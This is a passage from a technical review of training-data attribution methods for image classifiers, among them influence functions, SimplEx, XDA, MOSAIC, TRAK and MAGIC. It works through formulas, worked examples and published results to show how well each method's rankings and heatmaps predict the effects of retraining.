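They also tried influence functions, but the top-ranked images were often badly fitted outliers, the problem that RelatIF addresses. Gradient cosine similarity is roughly RelatIF without curvature. If the damping constant λ is much larger than the curvatures in H, then H + λI is close to λI, and the version of RelatIF that divides by the size of the parameter shift ranks training images in nearly the same order as the cosine.

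The map depends on the test image as well as the training image. Bacha and George trained a network on Pascal VOC photographs that could have several labels, then took one training photograph of a person and a dog. The map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. A second training photograph, of a person and a cat, gave a similar result. SIC's support map would look the same whichever test image was used.

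In both examples the test images came from different classes, so the examples don't show whether two test photographs of dogs, one spotted and one black, would produce different maps. Some of the maps' dependence on the test image could come from the label alone, since the label enters the loss and therefore the test gradient.

The appearance of the map also depends on the encoder. When Bacha and George used a vision transformer, their maps had a visible grid because the transformer reads an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They also computed maps from the activations inside a convolutional network. The highlighted object stayed much the same from layer to layer until the last convolutional layer, where the map spread over a larger part of the photograph.

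### A gradient measures sensitivity

Bacha and George illustrate the idea with a ridge regression, a linear model whose training penalises large weights. The model has two input features and is small enough to solve exactly. The correct output is the sum of the two features. Only one training point, (0, c), has a nonzero second feature, so only that point provides information about the feature.

The prediction for a test point x* is an exact sum over the training points:

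prediction = Σᵢ yᵢ x*ᵀ A xᵢ, where A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

Here X contains the training points, yᵢ is the label of point i and λ is the strength of the penalty. Each term also splits exactly between the two features, because x*ᵀAxᵢ is a sum over the features of xᵢ.

Suppose c = 2, λ = 1 and the test point is (0, 3). The model predicts 3 × 4/5 = 2.4, below the correct answer of 3 because of the penalty. The whole 2.4 comes from the second feature of the training point (0, 2).

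This split multiplies each feature's value by a coefficient. The method for neural networks omits the multiplication and uses the gradient alone, which can give a very different answer. Suppose another training point is (5, 0), with a label of 5. With A and the labels held fixed, the two measures are:

| Training point | Label | Contribution of second feature | Gradient for second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
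| (0, 2) | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |

A gradient map would highlight the second feature of (5, 0) most strongly, even though that feature is zero and contributes nothing. The gradient is correct, but it measures how quickly the training point's effect on the prediction would change if the feature changed, not how much of that effect comes from the feature. Likewise, a bright area in Bacha and George's maps means that small changes there would alter the influence score, which is weaker than saying that the influence comes from that area.

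For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by a feature's value gives that feature's exact contribution. This is harder for images because the networks are not linear and a pixel value of zero usually means black, which may be informative. Measuring a contribution therefore requires a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of the features.

### Explaining an embedding as a mixture of examples

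SimplEx uses such a baseline. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, developed it for networks whose last layer is linear. A user first chooses a set of examples, called the corpus. SimplEx then finds the mixture of corpus embeddings closest to the embedding h of the test image:

h ≈ Σ_c w_c h_c

The weights w_c lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Because the last layer is linear, the test image's class scores are also a mixture of the corpus images' class scores, with the same weights.

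SimplEx and a Nadaraya-Watson head both use weights that add up to one. The Nadaraya-Watson head sets each weight from that image's distance to the test embedding, while SimplEx chooses all the weights together to reconstruct the test embedding. SimplEx also reports the residual, which is the distance between the test embedding and the best mixture. A large residual is a sign that the corpus cannot explain the image.

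SimplEx then divides each corpus image's share among its pixels. It starts from a baseline image x⁰ with embedding h⁰ and changes it gradually into the corpus image x^c along a straight line. At every point on the line, it measures how the embedding responds to each pixel. The average response, multiplied by the total change in the pixel, gives the integrated Jacobian:

jₖ = (xₖ^c − xₖ⁰) × average of ∂f/∂xₖ along the line

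Here k numbers the pixels and f is the encoder. The result for each pixel is a list of numbers, one for each number in the embedding. Adding up the lists for all the pixels gives the whole shift h_c − h⁰. To reduce each list to one number for a heatmap, SimplEx projects it onto the shift between the baseline and the test image:

pₖ = (h − h⁰)·jₖ / ‖h − h⁰‖²

If the mixture matches the test embedding exactly, these values, multiplied by the weights w_c, sum to one over all pixels and corpus images. For example, suppose the baseline embedding is (0, 0), the test embedding is (2, 1), and the corpus contains image A at (4, 0) and image B at (0, 2). Each image gets a weight of 0.5, and A accounts for 0.8 of the shift from the baseline and B for 0.2. If three quarters of A's embedding shift came from its first pixel and the rest from its second, those pixels would get weighted values of 0.6 and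 0.2.

These contributions are relative to the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is used. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a corpus image gets a contribution of zero because it has the same value in both. A zebra's black stripes could therefore disappear from the map.

SimplEx also differs from an influence function in what it measures. Its corpus need not come from the training set, and Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a doctor might build one from patients they know. An image not used in training can help to describe an embedding but cannot have influenced it. Even for a training image, a weight of 0.5 does not give the effect of removing the image and retraining. For a prototype classifier, SimplEx would explain a test embedding in terms of familiar photographs, whether or not the classifier compares the test image with them.

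### Relevance on both images

DualView comes closer to the training data, ranking training images by their contributions to an SVM's class scores. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of DualView that renames this ranking DualDA and calls the heatmap stage XDA.

The newer version also ties the ranking more closely to influence. Yolcu and colleagues prove that if we slightly reduce one training image's weight when fitting the SVM, the class scores change at a rate equal to that image's contributions. The proof excludes images that lie exactly on the SVM's margin, and it covers only tiny changes in weight, so removing an image entirely can have a different effect.

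XDA uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each contribution among pixels. Suppose a training photograph of a zebra has a coefficient of 0.3 for the zebra class, its embedding is (1, 3), and the test embedding is (2, 1). The dot product is 5 and the contribution is 1.5, of which 0.6 comes from the first number in the embeddings and 0.9 from the second. XDA passes these amounts back through the encoder twice, once to the pixels of the test image and once to those of the training photograph. The pixel values in each resulting heatmap should add up to roughly 1.5.

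Both maps depend on the pair of images. If the test embedding changed to (2, 0), all the relevance would come from the first number, and the map on the zebra photograph would change. Adding the test-image maps for every training image gives approximately the ordinary relevance map for the class. XDA can therefore split this map into parts, one for each training image. Unlike BiLRP, it does not link individual pixels in one image to pixels in the other. ExPLAIND, the decomposition of Eichin and colleagues, divides a prediction among training images, parameters and training steps, but not among pixels.

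In one case from Yolcu and colleagues, the breakdown explains a result that no single heatmap over the test image could. A network correctly labelled a photograph as a wolf, but the ordinary relevance map marked the eyes and snout as evidence against that label. The training images with the largest negative contributions were all foxes, and XDA highlighted their eyes and noses. Two of the four wolves with the largest positive contributions had clearly visible faces, and for those two the test animal's face counted as evidence for a wolf. The face counted against "wolf" overall because the classifier associated it more with foxes.

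Yolcu and colleagues also checked the maps by erasing parts of a handwritten 2 used as a test image. Of the five training images that contributed most, three shared the test digit's curved top and two did not. Erasing the top reduced the contributions of those three by about 67 per cent on average and those of the other two by about 51 per cent. Erasing the base instead reduced them by about 60 and 70 per cent respectively. The differences are in the direction the maps suggest, but all five contributions fell by more than half in both cases. The experiment used only one digit and altered only the test image, so it did not check the maps on the training images.

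XDA's training-image maps show which features of a photograph the SVM uses to compare it with the test image, but not which features led the encoder to learn that comparison.

### Applying the method to a prototype classifier

We don't need a surrogate for a Nadaraya-Watson head, because support influence has an exact formula that we can differentiate through the encoder. The derivation below starts from Wang and Sabuncu's definition, and we have not tested it experimentally.

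Support influence is log p − log p₋ᵢ, where p is the true class's probability and p₋ᵢ is the same probability after removing support image i. The pixels of image i affect only p, because the classifier computes p₋ᵢ without that image. Let w be the image's weight, dᵢ its distance from the test image and τ the temperature. Differentiating log p then gives the gradient of support influence with respect to the pixels:

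- for an image of the true class, −[w(1 − p)/(pτ)] ∂dᵢ/∂xᵢ
- for an image of any other class, (w/τ) ∂dᵢ/∂xᵢ

The factor in front of ∂dᵢ/∂xᵢ is the same for every pixel, so within one support image the influence heatmap has the same pattern as a gradient map of the distance. The factor only sets the map's overall strength and sign. For images A, B and C in the earlier example, with p = 0.8 and τ = 1, the factors have sizes 0.125, 0.075 and 0.2. If their distances were equally sensitive to the pixels, C's map would be the brightest, even though A has the largest influence.

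The pattern itself can be misleading. The gradient of the distance is

∂dᵢ/∂xᵢ = [(f(xᵢ) − f(x))/dᵢ] · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xᵢ

so it depends on the difference between the two embeddings. Suppose the first number in each embedding measures stripes and the second measures grass. If the test embedding is (5, 1) and the support embedding is (5, 3), the difference is (0, 2). The gradient map then highlights only pixels that affect the grass number, although it is the stripes that make the two photographs similar.

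Comparing the support image with a baseline corrects this. If a blank image has the embedding (0, 0), its squared distance from the test embedding is 26, compared with 4 for the support image. The support image's stripes reduce the squared distance by 25, and its grass increases it by 3. Averaging gradients along a line from the blank image, as SimplEx does, would divide these amounts among the pixels. For a distance-based classifier, this kind of contribution map is easier to interpret than a plain gradient.

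Class means have a similar problem. With the score −‖q − c‖², where q is the test embedding and c the mean of n support embeddings, the gradient with respect to each support embedding is 2(q − c)/n, which is the same for every image in the class. In the example with embeddings 1, 4 and 10 and a test embedding of 6, a small increase in any of the three raises the score at a rate of 2/3, although removing them has very different effects. The gradient maps of these images can differ only because of how the encoder responds to each image's pixels.

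These formulas cover only the direct effect of a support image. If the image was also used to train the encoder, Koh and Liang's pixel formula estimates its effect through the encoder's weights, using a test gradient that accounts for how the class means change with those weights. For small changes to the image, the two maps can be added if both measure changes in the test loss.

### Influence through sparse features

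A pixel map shows where in a training image the influence lies, but not whether a highlighted patch matters for its colour, its texture or the object it belongs to. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MOSAIC, which divides influence among features as well as image patches. MOSAIC was developed for vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text.

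MOSAIC uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of 8,192. At most 128 features can be active at each word or image patch. Training encourages each visual feature to stay within a few connected regions, match the phrases that describe those regions, and be uncorrelated with the other features.

To explain a prediction, MOSAIC first retrieves candidate training examples whose gradients have large dot products with the test gradient. It then estimates the influence of each candidate with EK-FAC. The contribution of feature j at position t in a training example is

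Aₜⱼ = −rₜⱼ ∂P/∂rₜⱼ

where r is the feature's activation and P is the influence estimate before its change of sign, g(z)ᵀC⁻¹g(zᵢ), with EK-FAC's approximation C in place of H. An inactive feature gets zero, so the formula avoids the problem in the ridge example, where the gradient highlighted a feature whose value was zero. Adding up the contributions over positions gives a total for each feature, and displaying them patch by patch gives a heatmap for each feature. The formula is still an approximation, because it uses the derivative only at the present activation.

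Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on two models with about two billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. The tasks were captioning everyday photographs (VizWiz), classifying findings in chest X-rays (CheXpert) and answering questions about images (GQA). Adding the autoencoder changed performance little. Gemma's accuracy on GQA, for example, fell from 59.1 to 58.7 per cent, although an autoencoder at an earlier layer lowered it to 33.2 per cent. MOSAIC's features covered less of each image than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For Qwen on GQA, the share of patches where a feature was active fell from 69 to 12 per cent.

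For one VizWiz photograph of a medicine bottle, the influential training examples included cough medicine and similar containers. The features behind their influence responded to medicine, bottles and the wooden surface under the object. In a chest X-ray example about edema, the most influential training case was labelled for a different finding, but its report described congestion of the blood vessels in the lungs, a condition closely related to edema.

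Yao and colleagues found that the high-ranking features mattered to the model's answers. For each test example, they ranked features by their total influence across the retrieved training examples, then removed the highest-ranked ones from the model's computation. For Gemma on GQA, removing the top 256 changed 38.3 per cent of answers, compared with 8.3 per cent when they ranked features by activation. Keeping only the top 64 preserved the original answer in 75.0 per cent of cases, compared with 48.3 per cent when ranked by activation. Trends were similar on the other datasets and for Qwen.

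The experiment is good evidence about the features but only indirect evidence about the training data, because it changed a trained model's computation without removing any training example or patch. Yao and colleagues describe their scores as approximations of the effect of full retraining and list stronger checks against retraining as future work.

They also recomputed influence after removing the image from each test example. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same with and without the image, and −1 means the order is reversed. The last column gives the number of training examples retrieved both times divided by the number retrieved at least once.

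| Dataset and model | Features | All retrieved examples | Examples retrieved both times | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Qwen | 0.599 | −0.564 | 0.260 | 0.123 |
| GQA, Gemma | 0.543 | −0.755 | 0.183 | 0.051 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.584 | −0.793 | 0.279 | 0.021 |
| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.571 | −0.774 | −0.063 | 0.052 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.737 | −0.606 | 0.570 | 0.145 |
| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.795 | −0.797 | 0.850 | 0.026 |

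Yao and colleagues conclude that the image strongly affects which training examples support a prediction, while the features that carry the influence are more stable. Among examples retrieved both times, the correlation was positive in five of the six cases, so the negative correlations do not mean that the same examples reversed their order. The strongly negative ones probably arise because the two lists hardly overlap. If each list had two examples and none in common, and examples missing from a list tied for last place, the correlation would be −0.89 regardless of the order within each list. The lists come from the retrieval step, which uses only gradient dot products, so much of the change happened before EK-FAC ranked the examples.

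The choice of curvature estimate can also change the ranking. When Yao and colleagues tried an iterative calculation with the raw Hessian, none of the top ten training examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160. They chose EK-FAC partly because of this instability.

MOSAIC's patch maps are also less precise than they look. The autoencoder takes activations from a little over halfway through the model, after many layers of attention. A feature at the patch showing a bottle may therefore depend on other parts of the photograph, as in the transformer classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested.

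## Experiments that remove images or mask pixels

The most direct way to check a ranking of influential images is to remove an image, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. The equivalent check for a heatmap over a training image is to hide the highlighted pixels. For a prototype classifier with a fixed encoder, you can calculate the effect of removing a stored image algebraically, without retraining. The experiments below used ordinary networks, so for prototype classifiers they are evidence about the influence images have through the encoder's training.

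### Removing one image at a time

Influence functions accurately predicted the effect of removing training images on simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, which has a convex loss, on 55,000 handwritten digits. They picked a digit it had misclassified and retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. For a neural network, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, but this test was much smaller, with 2,616 parameters, a tenth of the digits and 100 removals. After each removal, they also trained the network for 30,000 more steps from its already trained parameters instead of retraining it from scratch.

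Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the exercise on larger networks. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed each of the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and continued training for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual influence for networks trained with weight decay, ordered from shallowest to deepest.

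| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates are generally worse for deeper networks. They are also usually worse for the median test image, which is closer to the predictions most people would want explained. However, each figure depends on a single test image, and for the small convolutional network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues removed images from the 30th percentile of the influence scores instead of the top, so the order further down a ranking is less reliable than the first few places.

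Weight decay had no consistent effect on the correlation. In a tiny network for classifying irises from flower measurements, where H could be computed exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was higher without weight decay, at 0.73 for the highest-loss image.

On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but retraining was a poor benchmark here. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs (passes through the data) on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing a single image would have a noticeable effect only if it changed the loss by a comparable amount. The low correlations could therefore come from bad estimates, noisy retraining or both. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) consider the cause of the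 fragility unclear, and in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* they re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

### Whether retraining is the right comparison

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the estimates match retraining poorly but dispute that this makes them wrong. They divide the mismatch into five parts:

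1. **Starting point.** Influence functions describe small movements around the trained parameters. Retraining from scratch can end at a different low point of the loss.
2. **Damping.** The constant λ acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Unfinished training.** If the network had not converged, further training changes its predictions whichever image is missing.
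4. **Linearisation.** The formula treats the response to a removal as a straight line.
5. **Approximate inversion.** Large networks require a shortcut for computing H⁻¹g(z).

Five sources of mismatch were measured on tasks ranging from small regressions to language modelling. The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch. Linearisation and approximate inversion, which are errors in the calculation itself, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

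Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ denotes the trained parameters, and Dⱼ measures how far the prediction for training image j has moved from the trained network's prediction. The second term raises the loss on the removed image, and the third keeps the parameters close to θₛ. With the usual classification loss, the first term amounts to training on the network's own output probabilities instead of the true labels. The trained parameters therefore already minimize the objective without the second term, so any change during further training is due to the removal.

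Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations between the estimated changes in test loss and three kinds of actual change:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
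| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation must be above roughly 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the correlations for retraining from scratch is. They are lower than Basu and colleagues' correlations partly because random training images have much smaller effects than the top 40. Basu and colleagues also found that continuing from the trained parameters gave similar results to retraining from scratch, but in this table the two can differ considerably.

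Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. This defence is convincing for finding mislabelled images, where the exact result of retraining hardly matters, but less convincing for explanations. Someone who sees a zebra photograph at the top of a list will probably assume that the prediction would have been different if the network had been trained without it. The PBRF instead describes how the finished network would change if we pushed it to fit that photograph less well while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. Its close agreement with influence functions is unsurprising, since Bae and colleagues built into it the assumptions that separate the influence formula from retraining. Researchers still use it as a benchmark. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups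 of training examples, compares its estimates with the PBRF rather than with the effect of reweighting the original training objective.

### The limit set by random seeds

The random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training images, limits what any ranking can predict. Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction as a sum of two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across seeds

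A better attribution method can reduce the first part but not the second. Suppose removing a photograph raises the test loss by 0.01 on average, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.005, we would need to train 800 networks with the photograph and 800 without it. We would learn almost nothing about the photograph from comparing one network of each kind.

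Most photographs in a large training set probably have small individual effects, so even a correct ranking by average influence predicts little about the next network trained. Fixing the seed removes the variance between training runs, but the ranking then applies to only one run, and another seed could produce a different ranking.

### Predicting the results of random subsets

Because single removals are so noisy, researchers now usually remove many images at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS) for this purpose. To calculate it for one test image:

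1. Draw random subsets of the training set and train networks on each.
2. Record each network's output for the test image, such as its confidence in the correct class.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the images in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Suppose three training images have scores of 3, 1 and −2. Summing the scores in each possible pair gives predictions of 4, 1 and −1. If the actual outputs for those pairs are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the LDS is 1 because the predictions are in the same order as the outputs, even though their values differ.

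Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training images, and averaged the outputs of five networks per subset to reduce the effect of the random seed. Averaging raises the highest score a method can reach. If the choice of subset and the seed contributed equally to the variance in a single network's output, a perfect method's predictions would have a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the outputs of single networks and 0.91 with averages of five.

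TRAK had an LDS of 0.355 with a small residual network on CIFAR-10 when it combined gradients from 100 trained networks. Influence functions and TracIn scored much lower. Park and colleagues also compared each method's scores with those of datamodels, which they treated as close to the best possible. The datamodels required training 300,000 networks. The correlations below are averages over 1,000 test images.

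| Method | Rank correlation with datamodels |
|---|---|
| TRAK, 100 networks | 0.26 |
| TRAK, 20 networks | 0.19 |
| Influence functions, last layer only | 0.03 |
| TracIn with gradient cosine similarity | 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.00 |
| Random scores | −0.03 |

Bacha and George rank training images by gradient cosine similarity, so the result for the cosine version of TracIn is a reason for caution about their method. A high rank on such a list is poor evidence that removing the image and retraining would change the prediction, though the list can still be informative about the finished network.

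Similarity between embeddings did no better at predicting the effect of retraining. For a prototype classifier, the nearest support images may therefore not be the ones that shaped the encoder. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a type of network that learns to place images near their captions, on captioned photographs. For each of 100 target photographs and their captions, they removed 400 training pairs (less than 0.5 per cent of the total) and retrained from scratch ten times. Removing the pairs selected by TRAK lowered the normalised similarity between the target photograph and its caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs selected by TracIn had no significant effect. For one target, the nearest neighbour, a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score, meaning that it made the match worse.

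*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK introduces a substantial error by treating the network as linear, but usually still separates highly influential images from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. The paper's proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most image classifiers.

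On CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. The test was easier in one respect, because Ilyas and Engstrom removed only 1 per cent of the images rather than half, and MAGIC's score fell as they removed more, up to 20 per cent. It was harder in another, because they predicted the behaviour of one network with a fixed seed, which TRAK and EK-FAC were not designed to do. The gap in scores therefore reflects both better calculation and a better match to the test. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten.

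Chen and colleagues, who developed MAGE and SPELL, point out that a single backward pass through training gives MAGIC's predictions for every possible subset. These predictions are most accurate for subsets close to the full training set, which is encouraging for experiments that remove a single image. But errors in a few images' scores barely affect the LDS, so a high LDS doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked image is the most influential.

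### Masking pixels in a training image

Bacha and George tested their influence heatmaps by keeping the highlighted pixels and hiding the others. They trained a small convolutional network on 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set and held back the rest. For each of 50 random test images, they chose the 20 held-back images with the highest gradient cosine similarity and computed a heatmap for each, making 1,000 pairs. They kept a fixed share of each held-back image's pixels, as highlighted by the heatmap, replaced the others with the dataset's mean colour, and trained the network on the masked image for one step. As a control, they kept the same number of random pixels instead.

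A good heatmap should lower the test loss more than the random choice does. Negative values in the table mean the step improved the prediction.

| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, top-ranked pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
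| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The heatmaps do better than random pixel selection at every share up to 60 per cent, so they contain some information about which pixels matter. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent even though each test image appears in 20 of them. The difference of 0.161 at 20 per cent is large enough that it would remain clear even if the intervals were considerably wider.

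About half of that difference comes from random pixels making the prediction worse rather than from top-ranked pixels making it better. The benefit of the top-ranked pixels also shrinks as more of them appear, from 0.156 at 10 per cent to 0.042 at 30 per cent, before growing again. If the heatmap had put the useful pixels first, adding more should not have removed most of the benefit. The whole image helped more than any masked version. This could be because the influence depends on many pixels together or because the network responds badly to partly grey images, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

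This test takes a single extra training step on images not used in training, although Bacha and George describe it as validation by "masking training images and retraining". It shows that the heatmap helps to predict what a finished network would learn next from a new image. It does not show whether the highlighted pixels in an actual training image shaped the network, or whether hiding them from the start would have changed the prediction. The test also favours the method, because gradient cosine similarity comes from a calculation of what one small training step would do.

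Koh and Liang retrained their classifier after using their pixel formula to alter training images. The classifier, which distinguished dogs from fish, had correctly labelled 591 of 600 test images. Altering just one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction for 335 of the 591, or 57 per cent. Altering two reversed 77 per cent, and altering ten reversed all but one. This is strong evidence that the formula finds directions in which changing a training image's pixels affects a prediction. However, they retrained only the last layer, where influence functions are most accurate, and they recomputed the direction after each of up to 100 small changes. The attacks also spread their changes over the image, so they don't test whether the influence came from the brightest region of a heatmap.

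A closer test would hide the highlighted region in the most influential training images, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with those from hiding regions of the same size elsewhere. However, the retrained network could learn to use the grey patches as a shortcut.

### Deletion, insertion and the choice of fill

Tests on ordinary heatmaps have the same weaknesses, and researchers have studied these tests for longer. A deletion test covers the pixels of a test image from the highest-ranked to the lowest and records how quickly the class probability falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Both tests require the network to classify images unlike its training images. If the probability falls when we cover a zebra's stripes, the network may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be reacting to the edges of a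 large grey patch.

The choice of fill can also reverse the ranking of the pixels. For example, a linear classifier might compute a class score of −5A + 2B, where A and B are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the image, A is dark (0.2) and B is bright (0.9), and both values favor the class.

| Fill | Change in score when we cover A | Change in score when we cover B |
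|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | +1.0 | −1.8 |
| Grey (0.5) | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| White (1) | −4.0 | +0.2 |

With a black fill, B looks important and A seems to be evidence against the class. With grey or white, A is more important than B. All six numbers are correct, but each measures the effect of replacing a pixel with a particular colour. Bacha and George used only the dataset mean, so their results could change with a different fill.

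Deletion and insertion scores can also disagree about the same heatmaps. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans, one trained normally and the other with an extra objective that makes its Grad-CAM heatmaps follow the image when it is flipped or cropped. The second network had the better insertion score (0.78 against 0.73), but the first had the better deletion score (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). A third score, based on removing whole regions, was 0.57 for both. These differences are no larger than the variation between the five test groups of patients, so none of them is firm. The scores also depend on both the quality of the heatmap and the network's tolerance of damaged images, and the extra training could have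 changed either. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreements instead of choosing the favourable score.

Deletion scores are more informative when compared with simple controls. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran deletion tests on 17 kinds of heatmap for a network that detects AI-generated photographs, and compared each with a random map, which ignores the detector. Twelve beat the random map on photographs with local AI edits, and eight beat it on fully generated ones. None showed an advantage on an earlier detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. That detector hardly reacted to the edits, so deleting them had little effect on its score. The result of a deletion test therefore depends on the classifier as well as the heatmap.

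Heatmaps made by masking ranked first on both sets of photographs, and no version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. This may be partly because masking methods build their maps with much the same operation that the test uses to score them. Kuturin and colleagues also mention avoiding unnatural fills by replacing an edited region with the same region of the original photograph, which is possible only when an unedited original exists.

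Their other controls included a map that always highlights the centre of the image. Bacha and George compared their heatmaps only with scattered random pixels, which break up any object in the picture. Objects in CIFAR-10 usually fill the middle of the frame, so a central patch of the same size would preserve much of the object and be harder to beat. An ordinary heatmap of the training image's own class score would also be a useful control. If it did equally well, the test would show that Bacha and George's heatmaps locate the object in the training image, but not that they locate the pixels that matter for one particular test prediction.

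## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers who build part of a dataset can know in advance what a correct explanation should contain. They might change some labels, plant a mark in the photographs of one class, or render birds from separate parts, and then check whether a ranking or heatmap shows what they put there. These tests don't require retraining a network for every image, and some also avoid choosing a fill. The main difficulty is that the network may not have learned to use the answer built into the data.

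### The class and subclass tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed two simple tests for rankings of training examples in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. One is the identical-class test, which a ranking passes if its top training example belongs to the class the model predicted for the test example. They argue that people who are shown a photograph of a dog as the reason for the label "cat" will distrust the model even when it is right.

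The identical-subclass test hides some of the label information from the model. Hanawa and colleagues randomly grouped the original classes into two new classes, A and B, and trained a model only to distinguish A from B. If A contains cats, frogs and trucks, a ranking for a photograph of a cat passes only if the top-ranked training image is another cat. Hanawa and colleagues used only test examples that the model had classified correctly.

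They tested 14 ways of scoring training examples on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. The first two results columns show average pass rates over all their experiments. The last column is for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where a random choice would score 0.10.

| Score used for ranking | Same class, average | Same subclass, average | Same class, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
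| Loss gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | 0.99 |
| Loss gradients, dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.71 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.10 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 | 0.20 |
| Last-layer embeddings, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 | 0.78 |
| Last-layer embeddings, distance | 0.880 | 0.631 | 0.75 |
| Last-layer embeddings, dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.20 |
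| All hidden layers, cosine | 0.871 | 0.738 | 0.71 |
| All hidden layers, distance | 0.848 | 0.691 | 0.61 |
| All hidden layers, dot product | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.31 |
| Raw inputs, cosine | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.29 |
| Raw inputs, distance | 0.615 | 0.644 | 0.26 |
| Raw inputs, dot product | 0.336 | 0.346 | 0.10 |

The Fisher kernel is an influence function that replaces H with a different curvature matrix. Both methods scored poorly because the same few images with large gradients repeatedly ranked highest. RelatIF, which corrects for this, did much better on average but barely beat chance on CIFAR-10. Of these scores, the distance between last-layer embeddings is the most similar to what a prototype classifier uses. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, this distance passed the class test every time.

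### Why passing does not show influence

Gradient cosine similarity does well on the class test largely because the label is part of the calculation. Hanawa and colleagues show that for logistic regression the score is a product of two cosines:

cosine score = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

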